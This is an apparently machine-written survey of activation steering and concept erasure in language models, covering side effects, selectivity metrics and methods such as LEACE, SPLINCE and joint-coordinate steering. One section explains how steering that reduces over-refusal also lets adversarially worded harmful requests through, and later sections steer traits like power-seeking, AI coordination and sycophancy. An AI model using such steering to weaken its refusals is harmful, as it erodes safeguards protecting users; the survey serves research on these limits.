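For example, Arkansas won the American college basketball championship in 1994. If the prompt contains a text that names Duke as the winner, a faithful model should answer "Duke". It should answer "Arkansas" if there is no text, or if the text only mentions that Kentucky won in 1996.

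Goyal and Daumé tested five methods, including difference in means and linear probes, on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the edits worked, and the models largely kept their general abilities. The main exception was a trained steering vector that reduced Qwen's MMLU accuracy by almost half. Control specificity was also good, in that the steered models refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as often as before and were about as accurate on questions that came without a text.

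Every method had poor robust specificity. Steering made all four models easier to mislead with adversarial wording, and the loss ranged from a modest amount to about half of their original resistance. The methods that best reduced needless refusals often weakened this resistance the most. Steering also made the models more easily distracted by irrelevant text. Llama 8B got about half of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly despite such text, and Qwen got most of them wrong.

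### Why the related behaviour held only on ordinary inputs

The way Goyal and Daumé chose their settings is part of the explanation. For needless refusals, they picked the strength that gave the largest gap between the model's willingness to help with harmless requests and its willingness to help with harmful ones. This would have excluded any strength that made the model much more willing to help with ordinary harmful requests, so the good result for control specificity is partly due to the selection method. They did not consider adversarial wording when choosing the strength. Raj's settings also held up better on the benchmarks used to choose them than on GSM8K.

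Goyal and Daumé also tried to protect the related behaviour directly by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. This made little difference. With or without these examples, the models refused ordinary harmful requests and had trouble with adversarial ones.

To find out why, they compared activations at one layer. Harmful requests with adversarial wording lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0, and steering lowers every score by 2.

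| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary wording | 5 | 3 | still refuses |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 1 | −1 | now helps |
| Harmful, adversarial wording | 1 | −1 | now helps |

The same shift that stops the model from needlessly refusing a harmless request also makes it comply with a harmful one it should refuse. A test with only ordinary harmful requests would miss this damage. If real activations behave like this, no steering strength can fix the first error without causing the second. The evidence that they do is only suggestive, because Goyal and Daumé plotted just the two main axes of variation, and the two kinds of request could differ along others.

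For unfaithful answers, a simpler explanation is that the training examples include no irrelevant texts. In the positive examples the model follows a relevant text in its prompt, and in the negative examples it ignores the same text. This contrast can't teach a vector to distinguish relevant texts from irrelevant ones. A vector for following whatever the prompt contains would fit these examples perfectly and would fail in the same way the steered models did. The extra training examples for this case had no text in the prompt, so they didn't supply the missing contrast either. The failure is arguably due to a target that the examples defined too broadly, rather than a side effect.

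### Base models and fine-tuned models

Siu and colleagues, like Goyal and Daumé, tested only models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and this fine-tuning may affect how selective steering is. Raedler, Li and colleagues tested steering against social stereotypes in models with and without such fine-tuning in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only been pretrained, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

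Raedler and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can hide this difference. For example, suppose a model completes 100 sentences, giving 50 stereotyped completions, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that are unrelated to it.

| | Stereotyped | Contradicts the stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Edit A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Edit B | 50 | 40 | 10 |

A score that counts only completions contradicting the stereotype rises from 30 to 40 with either edit, but edit B removes no stereotyped completions. Reporting all three counts would show the difference between the edits.

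Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic*, meaning they vary mostly along a few directions. Different behaviours would then have to share those directions, and a steering vector for one would affect the others more. This is a hypothesis from a short workshop paper, but if it is right, steering methods tested on pretrained models will look more selective than they are in the fine-tuned models that people use.

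### Choosing which behaviours to measure

The side effects that researchers measure can depend on which other concepts they test. When Siu and colleagues reduced refusal, the average side effect was 0.9 points on reasoning and 12.9 points on social behaviours.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily solve this, because the entanglement score, like SteerScope's average, can dilute a single large loss. If one score falls by 12 points and three others stay the same, the entanglement is √(144/4) = 6. Adding twelve more unaffected data sets lowers it to √(144/16) = 3, although the edit does the same harm. Results for each behaviour are therefore more informative than the combined score.

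The score also has to be able to move. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma scored 0 on GSM8K before any steering because it didn't follow the required answer format. Its unchanged score after steering says nothing about its arithmetic. (They also graded the answers more leniently and found no clear loss.)

Luo and colleagues found that a vector that steers a model against sycophancy may make it oppose users who are right as well as those who are wrong. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a test that uses only false claims can miss this. The model almost never agreed with plainly false claims even before steering, so that score could hardly fall. Agreement with true claims, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. On matters of opinion where either side is reasonable, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other.

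Ong and colleagues measure side effects more broadly. They first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour without degrading the text. Within that range, they estimate how fast each of 67 behaviours changes as the strength increases, and they average these slopes over prompts. They put the averages in a table with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured one. A positive entry means that steering makes the measured behaviour more common, and a negative entry means that steering makes it rarer, so the table keeps the signs that the entanglement score discards. The prompts must give each behaviour a chance to appear, because a model can't show sycophancy, for example, if no user states an opinion. Slopes can miss some side effects, because a behaviour that first rises and then falls with strength can have a slope near zero.

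Even a test of 67 behaviours may miss the one that changes. Researchers tend to choose auxiliary concepts related in meaning to the target, but a model's associations can be arbitrary. Hahm and colleagues, for example, trained a model to associate owls with acacia trees. Someone who didn't know about the training documents would have had no reason to ask a model steered towards owls about trees.

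## Erasing one concept while keeping another

Concept erasure is an edit that stops classifiers from predicting a chosen concept from a model's activations. For example, an employer who uses a model to sort biographies by profession might want to erase gender first. Gender is the target concept, and profession is the auxiliary concept, which should stay as easy to predict as before. Most erasure methods protect only against linear classifiers, but this restriction makes it possible to prove what an edit removes and what it can preserve.

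### Removing one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), one of the removal methods in the BERT comparison. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the target concept, then applies directional ablation along the classifier's weight vector, so that classifier can no longer predict the concept. The process stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the concept's most common value.

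Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors in which many words lean male or female. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it.

One round is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction w usually differs from v, the difference in means between the two groups. Suppose v = (1, 0) and w = (1, −0.5). Subtracting the component along w turns v into (0.2, 0.4). The groups' means still differ, and the next classifier can use that difference. Each round also removes a dimension that may carry other information.

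### A game between projection and classifier

RLACE, a method by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chooses the projection and the classifier together. It looks for the solution of

min over θ, max over P: sum of loss(y, θ·Ph) over all examples

where y is the concept's value, θ is the classifier's weight vector and P is a projection that removes k directions. Training alternates between a step that changes θ to lower the loss and a step that changes P to raise it. INLP makes one classifier useless at a time, whereas RLACE looks for a projection that leaves even the best classifier with a high loss.

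This game is hard to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages, and in practice its result is close to a projection.

The researchers compared both methods on short web biographies of people in 28 professions. They reduced BERT's final-layer activations to 300 dimensions, erased gender, and retrained a linear classifier to predict profession.

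| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. RLACE reduced gender prediction to that accuracy by removing a single direction, while INLP had to remove about 100 and lost 7 points of accuracy on profession. The number of directions doesn't explain the whole loss, since RLACE lost only 2 points when it removed 100.

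### Equal means

Searching for a direction is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the mean activation is the same for every value of a concept if and only if no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The loss here is a convex one, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that a convex loss at the average of several outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing every activation with the mean activation for its value of the concept therefore can't raise a linear classifier's average loss. If these means are all equal, the classifier then gives every example the same output, so some constant guess does at least as well as the original classifier. In the other direction, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant guess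 lowers the loss.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 0 for women and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for men. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this entry. But guessing "man" whenever the entry is above 0.5 and "woman" otherwise is right for all the women and half the men, or 75% of people if the groups are equally large.

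Erasing a concept with two values only requires sending v to zero, which directional ablation along v does in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares such a projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

Many edits send v to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It subtracts the mean activation μ, whitens the result (rescales it so that it varies equally in every direction), finds the component along the whitened v, and converts this component back to the original space before subtracting it:

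r(h) = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

Here W is the whitening matrix and P is the orthogonal projection onto Wv. With C as the covariance matrix of the activations and W = C^(−1/2), the formula for a concept with two values simplifies to

r(h) = h − [vᵀC⁻¹(h − μ) / vᵀC⁻¹v] v

LEACE therefore moves each activation along v, but uses C⁻¹v to determine how far. For example, let v = (1, 0), and let the activation's two entries, h₁ and h₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. Directional ablation sets h₁ to 0, so the expected squared change is 1. LEACE sets h₁ to 0.6h₂, the best linear prediction of h₁ from h₂, which reduces the expected squared change to 0.64. This doesn't bring the concept back, because h₂ has the same mean for both values of the concept.

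The smaller edit does less damage to the model in practice. *LEACE* erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven language models, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With SAL, a similar method that ignores correlations between entries and doesn't restore the mean, the loss rose to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

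Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so the additional loss with SAL is probably a side effect. Some of the increase with LEACE may also be a side effect, since even the smallest edit could harm other concepts.

### When the concepts overlap

If most professors in the data are men, men's biographies are more likely than women's to be about professors. The difference in means for gender then includes some of the direction for profession, so erasing gender also removes part of what distinguishes professors.

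*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) measured this damage through the covariance between the activations and each concept. For a concept with two values, this covariance points in the same direction as the difference between the mean activations for those values. In data where 90% of professors were men and 90% of the other people were women, erasing gender with LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance for profession, and erasing it with SAL left 0.1%.

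Their own method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in some versions), adds a condition to prevent this. Let a be the covariance direction of the target and b that of the auxiliary concept. SPLINCE finds the matrix P that changes the activations least while satisfying

Pa = 0 and Pb = b

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Whitening leaves these activations unchanged, so LEACE is an ordinary orthogonal projection.

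| Method | Matrix | Edited activation | What happens to b | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | (0, h₂) | becomes (0, 0.8) | 1 |
| SPLINCE | [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]] | (0.75h₂, h₂) | stays (0.6, 0.8) | 1.56 |

SPLINCE uses an oblique projection. It removes h₁, as LEACE does, but replaces it with 0.75h₂, where the coefficient is chosen to preserve b. This makes the change larger than LEACE's. Because h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, the expected squared difference is 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625.

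In this example, the expected squared change is 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle between a and b, so it grows quickly as the two directions get closer. It is 1.56 at the present angle of 53 degrees, but 33 at 10 degrees. When the directions are the same, SPLINCE has no solution, because no matrix can send the same vector both to zero and to itself.

### Results on biographies, stereotypes and pronouns

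In the biography experiment, Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male, and tested on data in which the two were uncorrelated. After each edit, they retrained the final classifier with a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE and SAL grew with the correlation, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and profession where accuracy was lowest. On the full data set of 28 professions, where the correlation is weaker, the advantage disappeared. Without retraining, accuracy was 81.1% with either SPLINCE or LEACE, compared with 81.3% without an edit.

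A second experiment separated stereotypes from facts about gender. A plumber is stereotypically male, whereas a waitress is female by definition. The researchers gave three Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They then estimated the factor by which these odds multiply when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence. They applied the edits to the last layer, aiming to erase the stereotype and keep the fact.

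| Model | Stereotype, unedited | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLINCE | Fact, unedited | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE always left factual gender with more influence than LEACE did. But a selective edit would leave the influence of factual gender unchanged, and by that standard LEACE did better in both Llama 2 models. SPLINCE raised their reliance on factual gender by more than half. Applying it to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the figure for factual gender to 78.17, about five times its original value.

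The third test used sentences with two professions and a pronoun, such as one in which a mechanic gives a clerk a present because "he" won the lottery. The model had to name the profession the pronoun refers to. The target to erase was whether the sentence matches a gender stereotype, and the auxiliary concept to keep was the correct profession. In two of the three models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods, especially on sentences that contradict the stereotype. With SPLINCE, accuracy fell as the researchers edited more layers, possibly because the method had to preserve a separate covariance for each of 40 professions.

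### Retrained and frozen readers

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) points out that LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same direction, so a linear reader can do equally well with either if its weights can adapt. In the example, both edited activations depend only on h₂. A reader with weights (c, d) on the SPLINCE activation computes (0.75c + d)h₂, and a reader of the LEACE activation can compute the same number by giving h₂ a weight of 0.75c + d.

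Holstege and colleagues had already proved the general version, that two projections that discard the same directions lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear reader to its unique best fit without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the predictions can differ, because the size of the weights the reader needs then affects the fit. In tests of retrained linear readers on image data, He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between the two methods, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

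This objection is weaker for interventions on language models, because nobody retrains the later layers after an edit. Suppose a frozen reader in the example computes 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. After LEACE it computes 0.8h₂, and after SPLINCE it computes 1.25h₂. The average gap in the reader's output between the two values of the auxiliary concept shrinks to 64% of its original size with LEACE but stays the same with SPLINCE. This difference can determine whether the output still crosses a fixed threshold.

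However, SPLINCE enlarges the signal and the noise in h₂ by the same factor, without recovering the information in h₁. This scaling may also explain why Llama 2 came to rely more on factual gender. The reader's response to h₂ rises from 0.8 to 1.25 because h₂ now also supplies the part of the covariance that came from h₁. On test prompts where stereotype and fact are uncorrelated, this would appear as an exaggerated response to the fact.

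The case for SPLINCE is strongest at the last layer, where a frozen linear step is applied directly to the activation. Holstege and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

### Conditional leakage

He and colleagues also show that the usual goal of erasure conflicts with keeping a correlated concept. They distinguish two ways of inferring gender from a model's activation on a biography. *Imputation* uses profession to guess gender. For example, if most professors are men, a professor is probably a man. *Conditional leakage* is the information the activation contains about gender among people in the same profession.

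Suppose there are equal numbers of professors and other people, and that 80% of the professors and 20% of the others are men. A linear score gives every professor 1 and everyone else 0. It reveals nothing about gender within either group, but men average 0.8 and women 0.2, since 80% of the men and only 20% of the women are professors. LEACE and SPLINCE both require these averages to be equal. If the score is still to separate professors from others by 1, it has to become something like this:

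| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Others | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5, but among professors the score predicts gender. Another edit could change the form of this difference but not remove it, because if men and women had equal averages within every profession, their overall averages would differ again. So when the target and auxiliary concepts are correlated, no edit can equalise the target groups' overall averages, preserve a linear signal for the auxiliary concept and avoid conditional leakage at once.

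The example also shows why accuracy on profession falls. The gap between a male professor and a woman in another job shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and these pairs make up 64% of all pairings of a professor with a non-professor.

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they introduced INLP in 2020. They warned that gender might still be readable among nurses even after it had become unreadable in the data set as a whole, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the difference in means within each group and leaves the difference that comes from the auxiliary concept. In the example, it would allow the original scores of 1 and 0.

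The test used embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. The auxiliary concept was a collapsed lung, and the target was a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The table gives the probability that a reader scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the reader detects | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
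|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, across all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An ordinary check across all images would miss this, because the tube was predicted there with a score of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE leaked about as much within each diagnosis but recovered most of the accuracy on collapsed lungs that LEACE had lost. Much of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, and neither method protects against that.

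TC-LEACE helps mainly when the correlation is strong. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated, its advantage didn't pass the statistical test He and colleagues had fixed in advance. None of their experiments used language models, but the argument about averages applies to activations of any kind. Anyone erasing a concept should therefore decide whether it must become unreadable overall or only among examples with the same auxiliary value.

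Another approach is to reduce the overlap between concepts before erasing anything. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure *interference* as the share of one concept's readability that is lost when LEACE erases another. They then train a transformation of the activations that lowers interference, and apply an existing erasure method to the result. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.9 points on average, with similar leakage. However, similar leakage overall wouldn't guarantee similar leakage within each group.

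### What nonlinear readers can still find

A nonlinear function can still detect a concept after the groups' means are made equal. In the example where an entry is 0 for women and −1 or 1 for men, the entry's absolute value is enough to identify each person's gender. The perceptrons inside a language model are nonlinear and could compute that absolute value, so later layers may still be able to use the concept after an edit in a middle layer.

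This happens with real data too. A small neural network still recovered gender from word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and with over 90% accuracy after RLACE. These results are consistent with the low completeness that Canby and colleagues found for both methods in BERT using nonlinear validation probes.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the game behind RLACE to particular families of nonlinear classifiers. The edit hid gender from the family it was designed for, but classifiers from other families could still predict it. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without also destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, activations could encode a concept as if it were encrypted, and removing it would require breaking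 the encryption.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the whole distribution of activations between groups instead of only the means. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the similarity of two activations as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. The mismatch between two groups is

(average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

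LEOPARD trains an orthogonal projection to make a measure of the mismatch between distributions small. In the limit of unlimited data, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The method works better after a version of LEACE has equalised the means, because the mismatch measure doesn't explicitly enforce equal means.

The table shows the results for BERT's activations on the biographies, with neural networks as readers. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

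| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Bringing accuracy on gender close to chance lowered accuracy on profession by at least 14 points, whereas RLACE lowered it by less than a point when it hid gender from linear classifiers only. Part of this loss is unavoidable. If the activations contain no trace of gender, a classifier must predict each profession equally often for men and women, although the real proportions differ. When the goal was to erase the dialect of tweets and keep their sentiment, FaRM hid the dialect better than LEOPARD did and preserved more accuracy on sentiment.

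Two papers from 2026 describe other ways to limit the damage from erasure. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the concept gradually. They find that erasure preserves more useful information in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. *MANCE* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that keeps edited activations close to those the model naturally produces. This could ease the problem that later layers were never trained on activations without, say, grammatical number.

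*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder that receives the concept's value separately from the rest of the activation. Under the paper's assumptions, if the network reconstructs activations perfectly and the rest is statistically independent of the concept, even a nonlinear classifier cannot read the concept from the edited activations. Supplying a different value switches the concept instead of removing it. But a nonlinear version of He and colleagues' result applies even to perfect erasure. If the edited activations are independent of gender and still predict a correlated profession, gender must be predictable from them among at least some people who share a profession.

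## Splitting a steering direction into separate concepts

If a formality vector also makes answers more cheerful, a researcher can try to remove the cheerfulness before steering. The simplest way is to subtract the sentiment direction. Other methods control both concepts together, break the vector into parts with a sparse autoencoder, or train a new direction on examples of what should and shouldn't change.

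### Projection

Let t and a be the steering vectors for the target and the auxiliary concept, both of length one, and let c be their cosine. Projection subtracts from t its component along a:

t′ = t − ca

The cleaned vector t′ is at right angles to a, but it also moves activations less far along t. The share of the original movement that remains is

t′·t = 1 − c²

For example, let a = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), so that c = 0.6. Then t′ = (0, 0.8), which keeps 64% of the movement along t. To restore the full movement, the researcher has to multiply the steering strength by 1/0.64, or about 1.56. The edit then has a length of about 1.56 × 0.8 = 1.25, which is 25% longer than the original.

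| Cosine c | Movement kept | Strength needed to restore it | Length of the restored edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | × 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | × 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.87 | 0.24 | × 4.11 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | × 10.3 | 3.20 |

A small edit raises the model's loss on ordinary text in proportion to the square of the edit's length. If the model is equally sensitive to t and t′, the restored edit therefore adds 1.56 times as much loss at a cosine of 0.6 and about four times as much at 0.87.

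Restoring the strength isn't always necessary. If t overlaps with a only because the formal examples were more cheerful, t′ contains as much formality as t did. This was probably the case when Xenos and colleagues deleted a topic direction from vectors built on skewed data, since the steering score recovered completely. But if the model's own directions for the two concepts overlap, projection also removes part of the target.

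The researcher also has to subtract the right vector. In the earlier example where formality = h₁ and sentiment = 0.5h₁ + h₂, the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are already at right angles, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing, and the side effect remains. The vector to project out is the one that *reads* sentiment, (0.5, 1). This gives

(1, 0) − 0.4 × (0.5, 1) = (0.8, −0.4)

which changes formality and leaves sentiment alone. Finding that vector in a real model is harder, because a probe at the edited layer may not read sentiment in the same way as the later layers do.

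Projection can't undo associations that later layers make, which may be why the behaviours that Hahm and colleagues planted remained after it. With several auxiliary concepts, the researcher has to remove all their directions together, because subtracting them one at a time can bring back part of a direction removed earlier, unless the directions are at right angles.

### Setting several concepts at once

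A researcher may want to control both concepts instead of holding one still. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, from October 2026, describes a method for this. It starts by replacing the usual addition with an edit that sets the amount along a direction u of length one:

h′ = h + (m − h·u)u

Here m is the desired amount, such as the average among formal examples. This edit sets the amount in every activation to m, so applying it a second time changes nothing. Addition instead moves every activation by the same distance each time.

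If two concepts' directions aren't at right angles, setting the second after the first changes the amount of the first. For example, a researcher might want an amount of 1 along u₁ = (1, 0) and 0 along u₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Step | Activation | Amount along u₁ | Amount along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set u₁ to 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Set u₂ to 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |

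The last step partly undoes the one before it, so only the concept set last ends up with the intended value. If the researcher reverses the order, the activation ends at (1, 0), with the right amount along u₁ and the wrong amount along u₂.

The method avoids this by describing the activation in different coordinates:

h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of each vector needed to build the part of h that lies in the plane of the two vectors, and r is the part outside that plane. In the example, z₁ = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and z₂ = 1.25h₂. The researcher sets z₁ and z₂ to the desired values and recombines the parts into an activation. Setting z₁ to 1 and z₂ to 0 gives (1, 0), whichever is set first. A final rescaling makes the examples with a trait average +1 and those without it average −1.

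Ogasawara and colleagues prove that if no steering vector is a combination of the others, changing one of these coordinates leaves the rest unchanged. They also prove, under the same condition, that every set of values is reachable, the order of the changes doesn't matter, and the edit never changes r.

These theorems are about coordinates and don't guarantee anything about the model's behaviour. The activation (1, 0) has z₂ = 0 but still has an amount of 0.6 along u₂, so a later layer that reads along u₂ will respond to it. The coordinates match the concepts only if u₁ and u₂ are the model's true directions for them and later layers read the concepts as z₁ and z₂. If the formality vector also contains some cheerfulness, changing coordinates doesn't remove it. Raising z₁ by 1 adds u₁ to the activation, just as ordinary steering does, so the new coordinates help only when the researcher sets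 their values instead of adding to them.

### How far joint coordinates separated behaviours

Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat, using vectors for traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. They scored each trait by how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows it. *Sensitivity* is the standard deviation of this score as the setting for a second trait changes, so lower is better. *Range* is how far the first trait can move while the second is fixed at −1 or +1. The table gives averages over ten ordered pairs of traits whose vectors had cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87.

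| | Addition | Setting traits in turn | Joint coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.51 | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 0.83 |
| Range, second trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, second trait at +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |

Even with perfect coordinate separation, joint coordinates removed only a little under half of the behavioural interference that addition causes. Some of that reduction came from setting values rather than from the new coordinates. For example, the vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were almost at right angles (cosine 0.03), and every method that set values had a sensitivity of 0.21 to 0.23 for wealth-seeking, compared with 0.57 for addition.

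Setting traits in turn gives an average sensitivity of 0.67 over both orders, lower than the 0.83 for joint coordinates. On this measure, joint coordinates avoid putting either trait at a disadvantage, but they do not reduce overall interference. The results differed for written answers, which a judge model scored from 0 to 10. Setting traits in turn moved the first trait's score by less than 0.2 points on average. Joint coordinates moved it by 2.2 or 3.3 points, depending on the second trait's setting, and plain addition moved it by 1.9 or 2.8.

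The results on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, were mixed. Joint coordinates gave a larger average range than addition with the second trait at −1 (0.69 versus 0.54), but a smaller one at +1 (0.38 versus 0.62).

Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time. Without steering, the model preferred the warm answer to 61.5% of questions. Steering lowered this to 30% with addition and 43% with joint coordinates, so it made the model colder. An additive version of joint coordinates gave 42%. This is puzzling because, according to the method's formulas, it should make the same edit as plain addition at the same strengths. After the change of coordinates, the average activations for sycophantic answers and for cold answers were still close together. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that the overlap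 between the two traits goes beyond the angle between their vectors.

### Why differences between texts reveal concepts

Projection and joint coordinates both require the researcher to know which concepts are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can look for these concepts without labels, but an ordinary SAE isn't guaranteed to find single concepts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) instead train an SAE on differences between activations, and prove that it finds single concepts under certain assumptions.

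In their example, the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each express five concepts but differ in only three. If activations are weighted sums of concept directions, subtracting one description's activation from the other's cancels the shape and object. An autoencoder trained on such differences therefore only has to account for concepts that vary within pairs. There may be fewer of these concepts than activation dimensions, even if the model represents far more concepts in total.

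Subtraction alone doesn't separate the three concepts that remain. For that, Joshi and colleagues require the autoencoder to explain each difference with as few features as possible. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in formality, a third only in sentiment, and a third in both. Features for formality and sentiment need an average of

(1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33

active features per pair. The alternative features "formality plus sentiment" and "formality minus sentiment" could reconstruct every difference equally well, but nearly every pair would need both, for an average of 2. The single concepts are the most economical description. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any other mixture also needs more active features on average.

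The proof fails for concepts that always change together. If every formal text in the data is also more cheerful than its casual partner, training favors one feature for the combination over two. The data must therefore include some pairs in which formality changes and sentiment doesn't, and others in which sentiment changes and formality doesn't. The two may still be correlated, and every pair may differ in most concepts. The proof also assumes that concepts have linear directions and that the researcher knows how many concepts vary.

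Joshi and colleagues tested the method mainly on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored it with the mean correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect. In simple data with two correlated concepts, the difference-trained SAE scored 0.90, a general-purpose SAE 0.58 and a linear probe trained with labels 0.77. On realistic data, its lead over the general-purpose SAE was smaller and labels mattered more. On sycophancy, for example, the difference-trained SAE scored 0.71, the general-purpose SAE 0.63 and the probe 1.00.

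They also checked whether each learned vector points in the same direction as the actual change in activation between texts that differ in one concept. Features with higher correlation scores generally did better. Steering biographies towards female pronouns took less strength with this method than with the general-purpose SAE, but they didn't check what else changed. In the tests by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, steering with features from this kind of autoencoder was poorly selective.

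### Dissecting a difference in means

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use difference-trained SAEs to find out what an existing steering vector contains. They published their method, Steering Vector Dissection, in September 2026. It has four steps:

1. *Pair the activations.* For every token in the positive examples, find the token in a batch of negative examples whose activation is most similar, and subtract the two. Each activation reflects both the token and its context, and matching similar tokens is meant to leave only the difference in context.
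2. *Train a small SAE on these differences.* It has 16 features, about four of which are active for any one difference. It has no constant term, so it has to rebuild each difference by adding positive multiples of 16 vectors.
3. *Name the vectors.* Steer the model with each vector and ask a judge model to describe how the answers changed.
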